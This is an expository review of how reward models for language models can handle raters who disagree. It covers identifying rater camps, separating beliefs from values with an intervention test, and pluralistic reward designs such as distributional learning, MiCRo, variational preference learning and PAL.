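The poem example shows why these assumptions matter. Even full rankings of three answers didn't identify the groups there, because the answers were fixed and groups could give them any scores. For the farewell speeches, the features would also have to capture formality, so the analyst might have to guess the relevant assumption beforehand.

| Result | What each anonymous rater supplies | Answers and scores | Can an analyst recover two groups? |
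|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* | One pair or one ranking of three | Any number of fixed answers, any scores | Not always |
| Zhang and colleagues | One pair | At least five fixed answers, every pair covered, any scores | Almost always |
| Zhao and colleagues | One ranking of four or more | Same answers for every rater, any scores | Always |
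| Chidambaram and colleagues | One pair | Scores from shared features | Not always |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | A favourite out of three | Scores from shared features that vary freely | Yes, if the other assumptions hold |

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated raters with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each rater chose once between phrases that might describe them. The researchers used expectation–maximization to infer groups and train a language model for each, then measured how often the best-matching model predicted each personality's choices.

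| Training data | First personality | Its exact opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices from two phrases | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Choices from three phrases | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Known personalities, large dataset | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Using three options instead of two helped with the opposite personalities, but most of the gap to training on known personalities remained. A choice from three options also contains more information than a choice from two, so some of the gain may come from that extra information rather than from better identifiability.

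### Linking choices by the same rater

Rater IDs address the problem more directly. If every prompt poses the same choice, as with the farewell speeches, identifying k camps takes at least 2k − 1 linked choices per rater. This matches the rule for rankings, since ranking 2k answers takes 2k − 1 picks.

With two choices per rater, an analyst can estimate only the average rate of formal choices and how much it varies between raters. The two equal camps would look exactly like a population in which 64% of raters choose the formal speech 75.5% of the time and 36% choose it 13% of the time. A third choice barely separates the two explanations. The share of raters who choose the formal speech all three times would be 29.2% with the equal camps and 27.6% with the other population. Telling the two populations apart would take a few hundred raters, so it is better to collect more choices from each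 rater.

Chidambaram and colleagues doubt that linked pairs are practical. A developer needs at least as many varied comparisons as features to recover all of one rater's weights, and realistic reward models have many features. But finding camps doesn't require a complete profile of each person. If the members of a camp share their preferences, an analyst can pool their choices once there is enough evidence of who belongs together.

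A long ranking also links a rater's choices, but only for one prompt. Raters who order four farewell speeches the same way may disagree about invitations. Twelve groups would require ranking 24 answers, which would be a lot of work for a rater.

### Adding answers that nobody rated

MoPLEx is designed to provide the benefits of long rankings without more work from raters. For each prompt, a language model writes extra answers, which the method places below all the answers that raters ranked. It then uses expectation–maximization to fit a mixture of Plackett–Luce models to the longer rankings. To save computing power, it calculates only a few answers' scores exactly and estimates the rest from those.

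Li and colleagues used ranking models trained on existing data to check the placement of the added answers. More than 81% of the added answers scored below the existing ones, and none reached the top two places. They acknowledge that some added answers may deserve a higher rank.

A more basic problem is that the method always ranks the added answers last, whoever the rater is, so they contain no information about which group the rater belongs to. Li and colleagues prove that the longer rankings identify the groups, but the proof relies on how often raters put an added answer first, which never happens in their data.

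MoPLEx still performed much better than earlier methods in two tests, UltraFeedback and Persona. In UltraFeedback, each prompt has four answers, ranked separately for helpfulness, honesty, following instructions and truthfulness. The four "groups" are these scoring criteria rather than people, and the researchers kept only prompts on which the criteria gave different rankings. Persona uses pairwise comparisons, and its groups are 12 profiles defined by age, sex and race.

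| | UltraFeedback, 4 criteria | Persona, 12 profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings assigned to the right group: MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% |
| Rankings assigned to the right group: best earlier mixture | 27.2% | 19.6% |
| Pairs ordered correctly: MoPLEx | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Pairs ordered correctly: best single model | 63.3% | 57.7% |

The 57.1% for Persona is too high to come from the choices alone. A choice between two answers has only two possible outcomes, so if all 12 profiles were equally common and saw the same kinds of prompts and answers, even a perfect method could identify the right profile at most 17% of the time. The prompts or answers probably differed between profiles, which would make the groups easier to find than camps of raters who all judge the same material.

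The evidence that the added answers help is mixed. The rule requires 24 answers per prompt for twelve groups, and on Persona the share of pairs ordered correctly rose from 65.1% with 20 answers to 76.4% with 26. On UltraFeedback, leaving out the added answers lowered the share only from 75.0% to 70.7%, still well above the 60.6% of the best earlier mixture. Most of MoPLEx's advantage there must therefore come from something else. The added answers may simply make training more reliable.

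### Using response times

Raters tend to decide quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when they are nearly indifferent. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use this pattern to learn about anonymous raters who each make only one choice.

They rely on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology. It treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence, which starts at zero:

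1. The total drifts at an average speed v, the difference in value between answers A and B for that rater. A positive v pushes it up and a negative v pushes it down.
2. Random noise moves the total up and down along the way.
3. The rater chooses A when the total reaches an upper boundary b, or B when it reaches −b. The time this takes is the response time.

A rater with a higher boundary is more cautious and waits for more evidence. Without response times, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry rule, in which the probability of choosing A is σ(2bv). The average response time is (b/v) tanh(bv), which is longest when v is zero.

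In the speech example, suppose nearly indifferent raters take ten seconds to decide, not counting reading time. Raters in camp 1 would then take about 8.3 seconds, and raters in camp 2 about 9. A divided population would therefore answer somewhat faster than a nearly indifferent one, although both choose the formal speech 53% of the time.

Echenique and colleagues estimate v from each choice and its response time t, then average the estimates. For very quick choices the estimate is roughly b/t, the speed needed to cover the distance b in that time, and it is negative if the rater chose B. They estimate b from the fastest responses, which depend mainly on the boundary. They proved that the average converges to the true average preference as the amount of data grows, however much raters differ. Under these assumptions, the worst-case loss that Gölz and colleagues calculated for pooled choices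 disappears.

Their method recovers the raters' average preference but can't show whether they are split into camps. For the speeches, it would estimate the formal speech's average advantage as 0.2, instead of the 0.13 that pooled choices imply. It would give the same estimate if every rater slightly preferred the formal speech.

In simulations, the error of a choice-only Bradley–Terry estimate stopped falling as the data grew, while the error of the response-time estimate kept shrinking. The real data came from 98 people who made 13,793 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. The researchers compared each method's estimate from anonymous samples with the average of estimates made separately for each person. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the response-time estimate reached about 0.998, while the choice-only estimate levelled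 off at 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement was small, and choosing between rewards is a much simpler task than comparing AI answers.

The method assumes all raters are equally cautious. If they aren't, the estimate of b converges to the boundary of the least cautious raters, which distorts the average. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate boundary for each known group, such as raters who use the same interface. An analyst can't do this for camps that are still unknown.

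Reading time is another difficulty, because two long answers may take minutes to read and only seconds to choose between. The researchers can correct for reading time if it is the same for all raters, and they suggest including answer length as a feature. They leave reading times that vary between raters to future work. Standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times, although recording them would take almost no effort.

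## Finding the assumption behind a camp

An analyst may know exactly who belongs to camp 1 and how often its members choose the formal speech without knowing what they assume. They choose it 83% of the time, which corresponds to a net advantage of 1.6. The example so far has treated them as 90% sure that the event is formal and as thinking the right speech is better by 2 at either kind of event. But raters who are only 66% sure would produce the same figure if they thought the right speech was better by 5 (0.66 × 5 − 0.34 × 5). So would raters who assume nothing about the event and prefer formal speeches by 1.6 at any event.

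### Beliefs and values appear only as a product

In the formula for a rater's choice, each situation contributes its probability multiplied by the difference in value between the two answers. If the analyst multiplies a situation's probability by some number and divides all the values in that situation by the same number, the product stays the same. For a rater who thinks formal and informal events are equally likely, and for whom the formal speech is better by 3.6 at a formal event and worse by 0.4 at an informal one, the formal speech also has a net advantage of 1.6 (0.5 × 3.6 − 0.5 × 0.4). The same adjustment works for every other pair of answers, so more comparisons on vague prompts won't help the analyst tell the two raters apart.

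Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. A football fan who bets on their own team may expect it to win, or may enjoy the money more on a happy day, and the bet alone doesn't show which. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory derives a person's probabilities from their choices, but it only works if a prize is worth the same to them whatever happens. That is often a reasonable assumption for money, but not for farewell speeches, whose value depends on the event.

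The problem also arises in perception, with three factors instead of two. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, point out that a person's expectations, the noise in their senses and the penalty they assign to errors multiply together. Without further constraints, many combinations of the three predict identical behaviour.

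### Working backwards from responses to priors

Perception researchers usually start from the Bayesian observer model, which describes how a person judges something uncertain, such as the speed of a moving pattern:

1. The pattern produces a noisy measurement in the person's nervous system.
2. The person combines the measurement with a prior, which is how probable they considered each speed before looking. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a speed is proportional to its prior probability times the chance that this speed would produce this measurement.
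3. The person settles on the estimate with the lowest expected loss, where the loss is the cost of each possible error.
4. Further noise, for example from an unsteady hand, may distort the response.

Researchers know only the pattern and the response. They search for the prior, noise and loss that make the responses most probable.

People tend to see a faint pattern as moving more slowly than a bold one at the same speed. The model explains this if people expect slow movement, because their measurement of a faint pattern is noisier, which gives the prior more influence. Stocker and Simoncelli (2006), in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, tried to recover that prior from people's choices. Five people repeatedly picked the faster of two drifting patterns, in 72 combinations of speed and contrast.

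The size of the illusion is not enough to identify the prior. Take a simplified observer with a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, viewing a pattern that moves at 10 degrees per second. If the prior has a standard deviation of 10 and the measurement has a standard deviation of 5, the average estimate is 8. Doubling both standard deviations leaves the average at 8, but the standard deviation of the estimates from trial to trial rises from 4 to 8. Stocker and Simoncelli therefore fitted the variability of people's choices as well as the bias. All five people had priors that peaked at the slowest speed tested and had heavier tails than a bell curve. With 18 parameters per person, the model fitted the choices nearly as well as a separate curve for each of the 72 conditions, which required 144 parameters.

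A prior estimated from one task might only reflect a person's habits in answering that task. *Cognitive Tomography Reveals Complex, Task-Independent Mental Representations* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2013) tested this with two tasks that used the same computer-generated faces. Ten people chose the more familiar of two faces in one task and the odd one out of three in the other. The researchers estimated each person's prior over faces separately from each task. The two priors from one person were more alike than priors from different people, and the prior from the familiarity task predicted odd-one-out choices as well as the prior from the odd-one-out task did.

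Some people's two priors differed, but this seems to be mostly noise. When the researchers repeated trials, people gave the same answer 76% of the time in the familiarity task and 62% in the other, and the more consistent people were, the more similar their two priors were (r = 0.69). That correlation is imprecise because it comes from only ten people. Neither task asked people what they liked, which is an advantage over preference data.

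More data don't always make a prior recoverable. Acerbi and colleagues simulated a person who reproduces short time intervals, with 500 trials in each of two ranges. The recovered prior had about the right average but was usually too narrow. Noise in sensing the interval and motor noise in pressing the button affect the responses similarly, so the fit could overestimate one and underestimate the other, and the prior then had to change to compensate. Using all 1,000 trials on one range helped only slightly, but measuring the motor noise in a separate experiment removed most of the error. They could recover the prior fairly reliably when they simulated the speed task instead.

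Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026) show more generally, in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, that if the noise is small and the same on every trial, a researcher who doesn't know the loss function usually can't determine the prior, because a different loss with a suitably different prior fits equally well. In a simulation with 10,000 trials, models with the wrong loss ended up with the wrong prior but predicted new responses as well as the right model did. Varying the noise, for example by showing the stimulus for longer or shorter times, usually makes it possible to identify both the prior and the loss, even if the researcher doesn't know how much the noise changed.

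Preferences can also be mistaken for expectations in movement tasks. Someone who keeps throwing short may expect a nearer target or may dislike the effort of throwing farther. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, developed a faster way to fit models that include such preferences, making it practical to check for this confusion. Once a neural network has been trained for ten minutes, fitting one person's 60 trials takes about ten seconds.

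### Giving raters more or less information

Varying how much the prompt reveals about the event is equivalent to varying the noise. The table shows how often camp 1 would choose the formal speech under four explanations of its 83%. The weak clue is three times as likely at an informal event as at a formal one.

| Explanation of camp 1's choices | Nothing stated | Weak clue that it is informal | "It is informal" | "It is formal" |
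|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure it is formal, stakes of 2 | 83% | 73% | 12% | 88% |
| 66% sure, stakes of 5 | 83% | 26% | 1% | 99% |
| 50% sure, stakes of 3.6 if formal and 0.4 if informal | 83% | 65% | 40% | 97% |
| Likes formal speeches by 1.6 anywhere | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% |

Even the weak clue separates the explanations, provided every rater reads it as equally strong evidence. Plain statements are safer because they leave less to interpret. They also let the analyst calculate the camp's prior. Let L be the log-odds of choosing the formal speech, log(share / (1 − share)), for each version of the prompt. Then

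p(formal) = (L_nothing − L_informal) / (L_formal − L_informal)

For the first row, this is (1.6 + 2) / (2 + 2) = 0.9. If a camp were less consistent, all three log-odds would be closer to zero by the same factor, so the estimate would not change. For the last row, the formula gives zero divided by zero, as it should, since nobody can infer what raters assume about a fact that makes no difference to them. With 30 raters in the camp and ten prompts in each version, the estimate for the first row would usually be within about 0.1 of the true value.

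### The intervention test

The same idea gives a test of whether a split is about facts or values:

1. Sort raters into camps by their choices on one set of vague prompts.
2. Give the same raters new prompts of the same kind. Leave a third of these vague, state in a third that the event is formal, and state in the rest that it is informal. Choose at random which prompts each rater sees in which version, and show the vague ones first.
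3. Compare the gap between the camps on the new vague prompts with the gap on the prompts that state the fact.

New prompts prevent raters from copying their earlier answers and reduce the risk that they will keep their first interpretation, as people did with the dress.

The new vague prompts are essential as a comparison. If every rater picks the formal speech 53% of the time and the analyst sorts them by a single choice, the two groups start 100 percentage points apart by definition. That gap will disappear on the next prompt whether or not it includes the added fact, so an analyst without the vague comparison would credit the fact for closing it. The gap also shrinks when the camps are real. In the speech example, groups sorted by one choice would pick the formal speech 70% and 34% of the time on the next vague prompt, a gap of 36 points.

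The analyst should also measure the gap in log-odds, since percentages bunch up near 0 and 100. Consider two camps that both think a formal event is 50% likely and differ only in values. For camp 1, the formal speech is better by 3.6 at a formal event and worse by 0.4 at an informal one. For camp 2, it is better by 0.8 and worse by 3.2. On vague prompts, the camps choose the formal speech 83% and 23% of the time, as before. When the prompt states that the event is formal, they choose it 97% and 69% of the time. The gap falls from 60 percentage points to 28 but stays at 2.8 in log-odds, so stating the event has explained none of the split.

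If the gap between the camps closes whichever way the prompt states the fact, the camps disagreed about the fact. If the gap stays the same, the likely cause is values or taste, but the raters may instead have skimmed the statement, or the analyst may have stated the wrong fact. For example, camp 2 may have been picturing a shy boss rather than a bar. If the gap closes partway, the camps may differ in both beliefs and values, or they may disagree about two facts, only one of which the prompt stated.

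Convergence can also mislead, because raters may read "the event is formal" as a hint that the developer wants the formal speech, and comply. One check is to ask them afterwards which speech they would prefer to hear at such an event. Another is to state an irrelevant fact in the same style, such as the day of the week, which should leave the gap between the camps unchanged.

### The closest experiments

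No published experiment on preference data appears to have found camps of raters and then had the same raters judge again with the assumption stated. Three studies each cover part of this test.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, changed what raters believed about a self-driving car. One group first watched the simulated car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. All three then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in each pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and left less room for error. A rater who expects the car to make mistakes has reason to prefer the cautious clip, even if they value speed and safety the same as other raters do.

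People who had seen the crash preferred caution more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we paired people at random from the two groups, the one who saw the crash would be more cautious in about two of every three pairs, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence, from the 138 of 259 participants who remained after attention checks and balancing of the groups.

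The crash may also have changed participants' values. Someone who has just watched a car hit an obstacle may care more about safety without thinking any worse of the car. In written comments after the videos, participants who saw the crash described the car less favourably, which suggests that their beliefs did change, but we can't tell from their choices whether their values changed too.

Malaviya and colleagues stated the missing facts directly. In the cleanest comparison, different raters judged the same answers with and without the added context. Three people judged each of 100 examples for each of three pairs of AI models. Agreement rose by about 3 to 5 percentage points for each pair, but none of the increases was statistically significant. On their measure, a unanimous verdict counts as 100% and a two-to-one split as 67%, so a 4-point rise is equivalent to about one example in eight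 moving from a split to unanimity.

Agreement was higher, at 79% to 82%, on examples where one answer met more of the stated requirements than the other. Without context, agreement on all examples was 66% to 71%. Part of the difference must come from selection, because raters agree more easily when one answer is clearly better. Still, the result fits the idea that context increases agreement only when it is relevant to how the answers differ. Raters given context also cited style and other surface features less often when justifying their choices.

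Pitis and colleagues built a dataset in which each prompt has two answers and two contexts, and the preferred answer changes with the context. For example, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An answer about vitamins and the history of the dish is better for a nutrition class, while one about restaurant sales is better for a business competition. GPT-4 Turbo generated the data, which include more than 20,000 judgments. Each context is either a short criterion or a scenario like the two above. When people checked 100 examples of each kind, they agreed with the intended preference 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

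This shows that a decisive context can produce near-perfect agreement on prompts that can't be decided without it. But the researchers designed the examples to be easy once the context is known, and nobody first measured how people split without it. Adding context to ordinary prompts probably raises agreement by an amount closer to the small increases Malaviya and colleagues found.

### Where to find candidate assumptions

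The test can only check an assumption that someone has thought of. The obvious way to find one is to ask the raters what they pictured. This takes little effort, and it may reveal a fact the analyst would never have guessed, such as the boss being shy.

However, raters may not know what they assumed. Houlsby and colleagues treat a prior as something that can affect people's judgments without being accessible to them. Raters may also work backwards from their choice, so someone who has just picked the teasing speech may say they assumed a bar because a bar would justify it. Asking before the choice avoids this but alerts raters to the missing fact, which may change their judgments. People's stated priorities can also be a poor guide to their choices, as with length in PRISM.

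It is better to ask raters after they finish choosing, about a prompt they haven't judged, and to ask for a description before offering options. The analyst can then ask how likely a formal event is and compare the answer with the probability calculated from the three versions of the prompt. Houlsby and colleagues' use of a second task suggests another check, in which raters could pick which of two guest lists is more likely to be for the farewell. Their answer should depend on what they believe about the event, not on whether they enjoy teasing.

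Lists of facts that queries often leave out can also suggest what a camp is assuming. Malaviya and colleagues sort them into facts about the user, such as expertise, age and location, and facts about the request, such as its purpose, audience and desired length. They had language models write follow-up questions for vague queries, and people judged about 76% of a sample of these questions to be important.

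A language model can also propose an assumption after reading a camp's choices. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label preferences while playing five invented users, then write a profile of each user from some of those choices. A reward model predicted 53% of the remaining choices correctly without a profile, 64% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76% with one inferred from 32, and 80% with the true profile. GPT-4 Turbo both made the choices and wrote the profiles, so real raters may be harder to describe. Accurate predictions also may not show whether a profile describes a belief or a taste. "Prefers formal language" and "expects formal events" would predict the same choices on vague prompts, so the analyst still has to run the intervention test.

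### What a named assumption makes possible

Once the test has confirmed an assumption, developers can add the fact to the prompts they give raters. They need to include prompts with each version of the fact, because if every prompt mentions a banquet, raters will agree but the reward model will learn nothing about bars. Some facts have only one correct value, and developers can tell raters what it is. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the known limitations of the system they are training, such as a vehicle's unusually wide turning circle.

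The fact can also become an input to the reward model, which then scores each answer for a given situation. If the situation is unknown when someone uses the system, the developer can average the scores over the possible situations. Pitis and colleagues show that the error in the gap between two answers is then at most

Σ_s p(s) |Δ(s) − Δ̂(s)| + Σ_s |Δ̂(s)| |p(s) − p̂(s)|

Here Δ(s) is the true difference in value in situation s, p(s) is the true probability of that situation, and the hats mark the model's estimates. The first sum measures mistakes about which answer suits each situation, and the second measures mistakes about how common the situations are. In the earlier case, the camps' guesses average 55% but only 20% of events are formal. A reward model that has learned the right differences, 2 and −2, still scores the formal speech 0.2 higher when it should score it 1.2 lower. The first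 sum is zero and the second is 2 × 0.35 + 2 × 0.35 = 1.4, which is the whole error. The developer needs to find out what events users are planning, because better comparisons would not fix this error.

Stating the context helps only if the reward model uses it. On Pitis and colleagues' scenarios, GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 75% of the time, and a much smaller model they trained on such data reached 96%. Even when the researchers asked for bad examples and said that poor answers should get higher ratings, GPT-4 Turbo still scored the originally preferred answer higher in 39% of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare AI answers. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

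The AI system can also ask the user. Whether a question is worth the interruption depends on how much the answer would improve the result:

Σ_s p(s) max_a u(a, s) − max_a Σ_s p(s) u(a, s)

The first term is the expected value of asking and then giving the best answer for the situation, and the second is the expected value of the best single answer without asking. Suppose again that the right speech is worth 1, the wrong one −1, and the polite compromise 0.2 at either event. If 55% of users are planning a formal event, the best choice without asking is the compromise. Asking raises the expected value from 0.2 to 1, so it is worthwhile unless the interruption reduces that value by more than 0.8. If 95% of users are planning a formal event, the formal speech is already worth 0.9 on average, so asking adds at most 0.1.

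Malaviya and colleagues' method produced about nine relevant follow-up questions per query, far too many to ask someone who wants a short speech. A split between raters can help choose among them. If the camps agree once they are told how formal the event is, but still disagree when told the colleague's age, the system should ask about the event. It can skip the question if the user has already mentioned a banquet.

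## Building several camps into a reward model

A developer who has confirmed what each camp assumes can give the reward model the missing fact as an input. But often nobody has identified the fact, or the camps differ in their values and no fact would resolve their disagreement. The reward model then needs another way to represent more than one judgment of an answer. Some designs record only how much raters disagree, some keep a separate score for each group, and some adjust the score to the individual rater.

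### A range of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each answer. In the simpler version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. The probability that a rater prefers A is the chance that a random draw from A's curve is higher than one from B's:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

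Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A categorical version replaces the bell curve with evenly spaced scores and a probability for each, so it can represent two separate peaks. Both versions train on ordinary anonymous comparisons.

The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They calculated r², the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers' mean scores. The rest comes from the spread around each mean, which missing context should widen, lowering r².

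| Training data | r², bell curve | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, pooled | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Pooling lowered r² in both versions, although the models' inputs did not include which question each rater had answered. The figures are comparable only within a column, because 0.53 is the r² for pooled data in one version and for a single question in the other.

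A developer can use the spread of scores to be cautious, ranking answers by their 1st-percentile score instead of their mean. With mean scores, the distributional models preferred the harmful answer on 31% (bell curve) and 32% (categorical) of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25% for the ordinary pooled model. Ranking by the 1st percentile cut the first two figures to 20% and 13%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell by two points for the bell-curve model and stayed the same for the categorical one. The improvement therefore came from the cautious rule, which also penalizes good answers that divide raters.

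The spread is also an imperfect sign of disagreement. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, models of this kind were only slightly better than chance at distinguishing contested pairs from those raters agreed on.

Comparisons alone don't determine the size of the spread. Multiplying every mean and every spread by ten, or adding a constant to every mean, leaves the predicted choices the same. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove this and suggest a remedy in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Neither change affects which answer ranks first, even when answers are ranked by their 1st percentile. They matter when a developer wants to compare spreads from two models, or to know whether an answer is good in absolute terms.

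The remedy adds two yes-or-no labels for each answer, which record whether its value is above a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which Φ equals the shares of "yes" labels. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 77% of raters put the formal speech above the lower one and 27% above the higher one. Then z₁ is 0.74 and z₂ is −0.61, which gives a spread of about 1.5 and a mean of about 0.1.

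Fang and colleagues trained small Llama models on four datasets with split votes. They tested a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. Accuracy was 72% with Bradley–Terry, 73% with the bell curve without the extra labels, and 78% to 82% with the extra labels. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, two of the three versions with extra labels did worse than Bradley–Terry.

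The experiments are weaker evidence about disagreement than the proof suggests. The proof assumes that the extra labels vary in the same way as raters' judgments. In the experiments, these labels came from another reward model or an AI judge, which gave each answer a single score. Such labels can teach the model which answers are good, which may explain much of the gain, but they don't directly show how much people disagree.

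### A margin that shrinks on contested pairs

It is simpler to keep one score and change how hard training pushes answers apart. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, add a margin m to the usual penalty:

−log σ( R(chosen) − R(rejected) − m ), where m = |votes for A − n/2| / (n/2)

The margin is 1 if all n votes agree and 0 if they split evenly. When the chosen answer is already ahead by 1, training pushes to widen the gap with a strength of 0.5 for unanimous pairs and 0.27 for evenly split ones.

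Most datasets don't have several votes per pair, so the researchers had Llama-3 70B produce ten simulated votes for each. To test the result, they asked three people to estimate how many out of ten people would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. On the 106 prompts that allow several good answers, the correlation between the reward model and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On the 44 prompts with a single correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The improvement is far from certain, because each of the six source datasets supplied only 25 pairs and the correlation fell slightly on two of them.

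The researchers warn that simulated votes may misrepresent real groups. AI judges tend to pick a winner even on contested pairs, which would make the margin too large where it should be small. Even if the simulated votes were perfect, the farewell speeches would get a margin of 0.06 and still end up nearly tied.

### Separate scores with a router

A mixture model keeps the camps' scores apart. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, train several small output layers, called heads, on top of a frozen reward model. Each head gives its own score, and a small network called a router sets the heads' weights w_k according to the prompt x:

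P(A preferred to B | x) = Σ_k w_k(x) σ( R_k(A) − R_k(B) )

Training has two stages. In the first, the heads and the router learn from anonymous comparisons, with a loss term that discourages the router from relying on one head. In the second, the heads stay fixed and the router learns from about 50 examples for each kind of context, such as a user who wants a scientifically rigorous answer. After each example, the method multiplies every head's weight by e^(−loss/τ), rescales the weights so they sum to 1, and trains the router towards them. A higher temperature τ makes the weights change more slowly.

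Suppose one head has learned camp 1's scores and another camp 2's, and they start with equal weights. A rater who knows about a banquet then picks the formal speech. Camp 1's head gave that choice a probability of 83%, and camp 2's head gave it 23%. At a temperature of 1, the new weights are 78% and 22%, as Bayes' rule would give. After enough such examples, the router will associate banquets with camp 1's head.

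Shen and colleagues tested the method on HelpSteer2, where the "groups" are scoring criteria such as correctness and verbosity, and on Pitis and colleagues' dataset, in which the better answer depends on the stated context.

| Reward model | HelpSteer2 | Pitis and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Mixture with fixed weights | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| MiCRo | 78.3% | 82.2% |
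| Larger model trained on more than 500,000 detailed labels | 71.1% | 84.0% |

The gain is large where the answer depends on context and small elsewhere. Performance levelled off at around 50 examples per context, so the second stage needs little data. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their contexts were explicit and partly artificial, while real users often leave their intentions unstated.

The main weakness is that the first stage has no rater IDs, so it can't link choices made by the same person. A head may therefore learn a combination of preferences that no group of raters holds. Because nobody supervises what the heads learn, one of them could also learn to favour harmful answers. Shen and colleagues suggest auditing each head on safety data and switching off any that fail.

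### A vector for each rater

Variational preference learning doesn't use groups at all. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, summarize each rater in a short list of numbers, z:

1. An encoder reads several of the rater's choices and outputs a bell curve over possible values of z.
2. The method draws one value of z from this curve.
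3. The reward model scores each answer using both the text and z.
4. Training maximizes the following quantity, averaged over raters:

E_z[ log σ( R(chosen, z) − R(rejected, z) ) ] − β D( q(z | rater's choices), standard bell curve )

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second is a penalty that grows as the rater's curve, q, moves away from the standard curve, so the vector should differ between raters only when their choices justify it. For a new user, the encoder needs a few choices but no demographic details. In the language experiments, each simulated user answered two to eight questions from a fixed survey.

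The researchers used GPT-4's ratings of answers to create user types, such as one that always prefers the more helpful answer and another that always prefers the more honest one. Variational preference learning performed far better than Bradley–Terry and kept an advantage when a quarter of the survey answers were wrong. When half were wrong, which leaves no information about the user, it did no better than Bradley–Terry.

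Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, got much less encouraging results with newer language models.

| Study and base model | User types | Bradley–Terry | Variational | Swap-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues, GPT-2 | 2 | 49.8% | 74.8% | – |
| Poddar and colleagues, GPT-2 | 4 | 53.5% | 61.5% | – |
| Kim and Kim, Llama 3B | 2 | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
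| Kim and Kim, Llama 3B | 4 | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| Kim and Kim, Llama 8B | 2 | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Kim and Kim, Llama 8B | 4 | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

With four user types, the encoder gave every user the same vector in all six settings that Kim and Kim tried, a failure called posterior collapse. It can happen because a strong reward model can predict most choices from the text alone, and the penalty is zero if the vector never changes. Training can then produce a single reward model that ignores the rater and only appears to be personalized.

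A reward model's user vector can vary between users without improving predictions. In the 3B test with two user types, 88% of the vector's components differed between users, yet the model was no more accurate than Bradley–Terry. A developer should therefore check whether predictions get worse when the vectors are shuffled among raters.

As a remedy, Kim and Kim pair each rater with an invented opposite who reverses every choice. Training pushes the average vectors of the rater and the opposite to be mirror images, which prevents the encoder from giving everyone the same vector. This adds less than 2% to training time. However, the invented rater differs from a real member of the other camp, because someone who reversed every choice would also prefer the speech that gets the colleague's name wrong, and real camps agree that the name should be right.

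Either method would handle real camps less well than the table shows, because each of its user types applies one criterion consistently and GPT-4's scores decide every choice. In PRISM, by contrast, about six conversations per person were too few to estimate individual preferences reliably.

Other methods use the rater's choices without compressing them into a vector. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether one model can infer a new person's reward function directly from a few example choices. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), as *P-GenRM* (2026) describes it, has a language model propose reasons for a user's choices and write a persona from them. A developer can read a persona, unlike a vector, and ask whether "likes formal speeches" should really be "expects formal events".

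### A position among shared prototypes

PAL, short for "pluralistic alignment", describes each rater as a blend of a few typical profiles. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, designed it to use what raters have in common while still adapting to individuals. In the algorithm from an earlier version, *PAL* (2024), each rater r has an ideal point a_r, a weighted average of K prototypes p_k:

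a_r = Σ_k w_rk p_k, where the weights are never negative and add up to 1

PAL scores an answer A by its negative squared distance from the rater's ideal point a_r, −‖f(A) − f(a_r)‖², so nearer answers score higher. Training learns the prototypes, each rater's weights and the function f, which places answers and ideal points in the same space. It requires comparisons labelled with rater IDs. For a new rater, the model only has to estimate K weights. *Modeling the Plurality of Human Preferences via Ideal Points* tests PAL on text summaries, generated images and artificial personas, and reports that a small network was competitive in accuracy.

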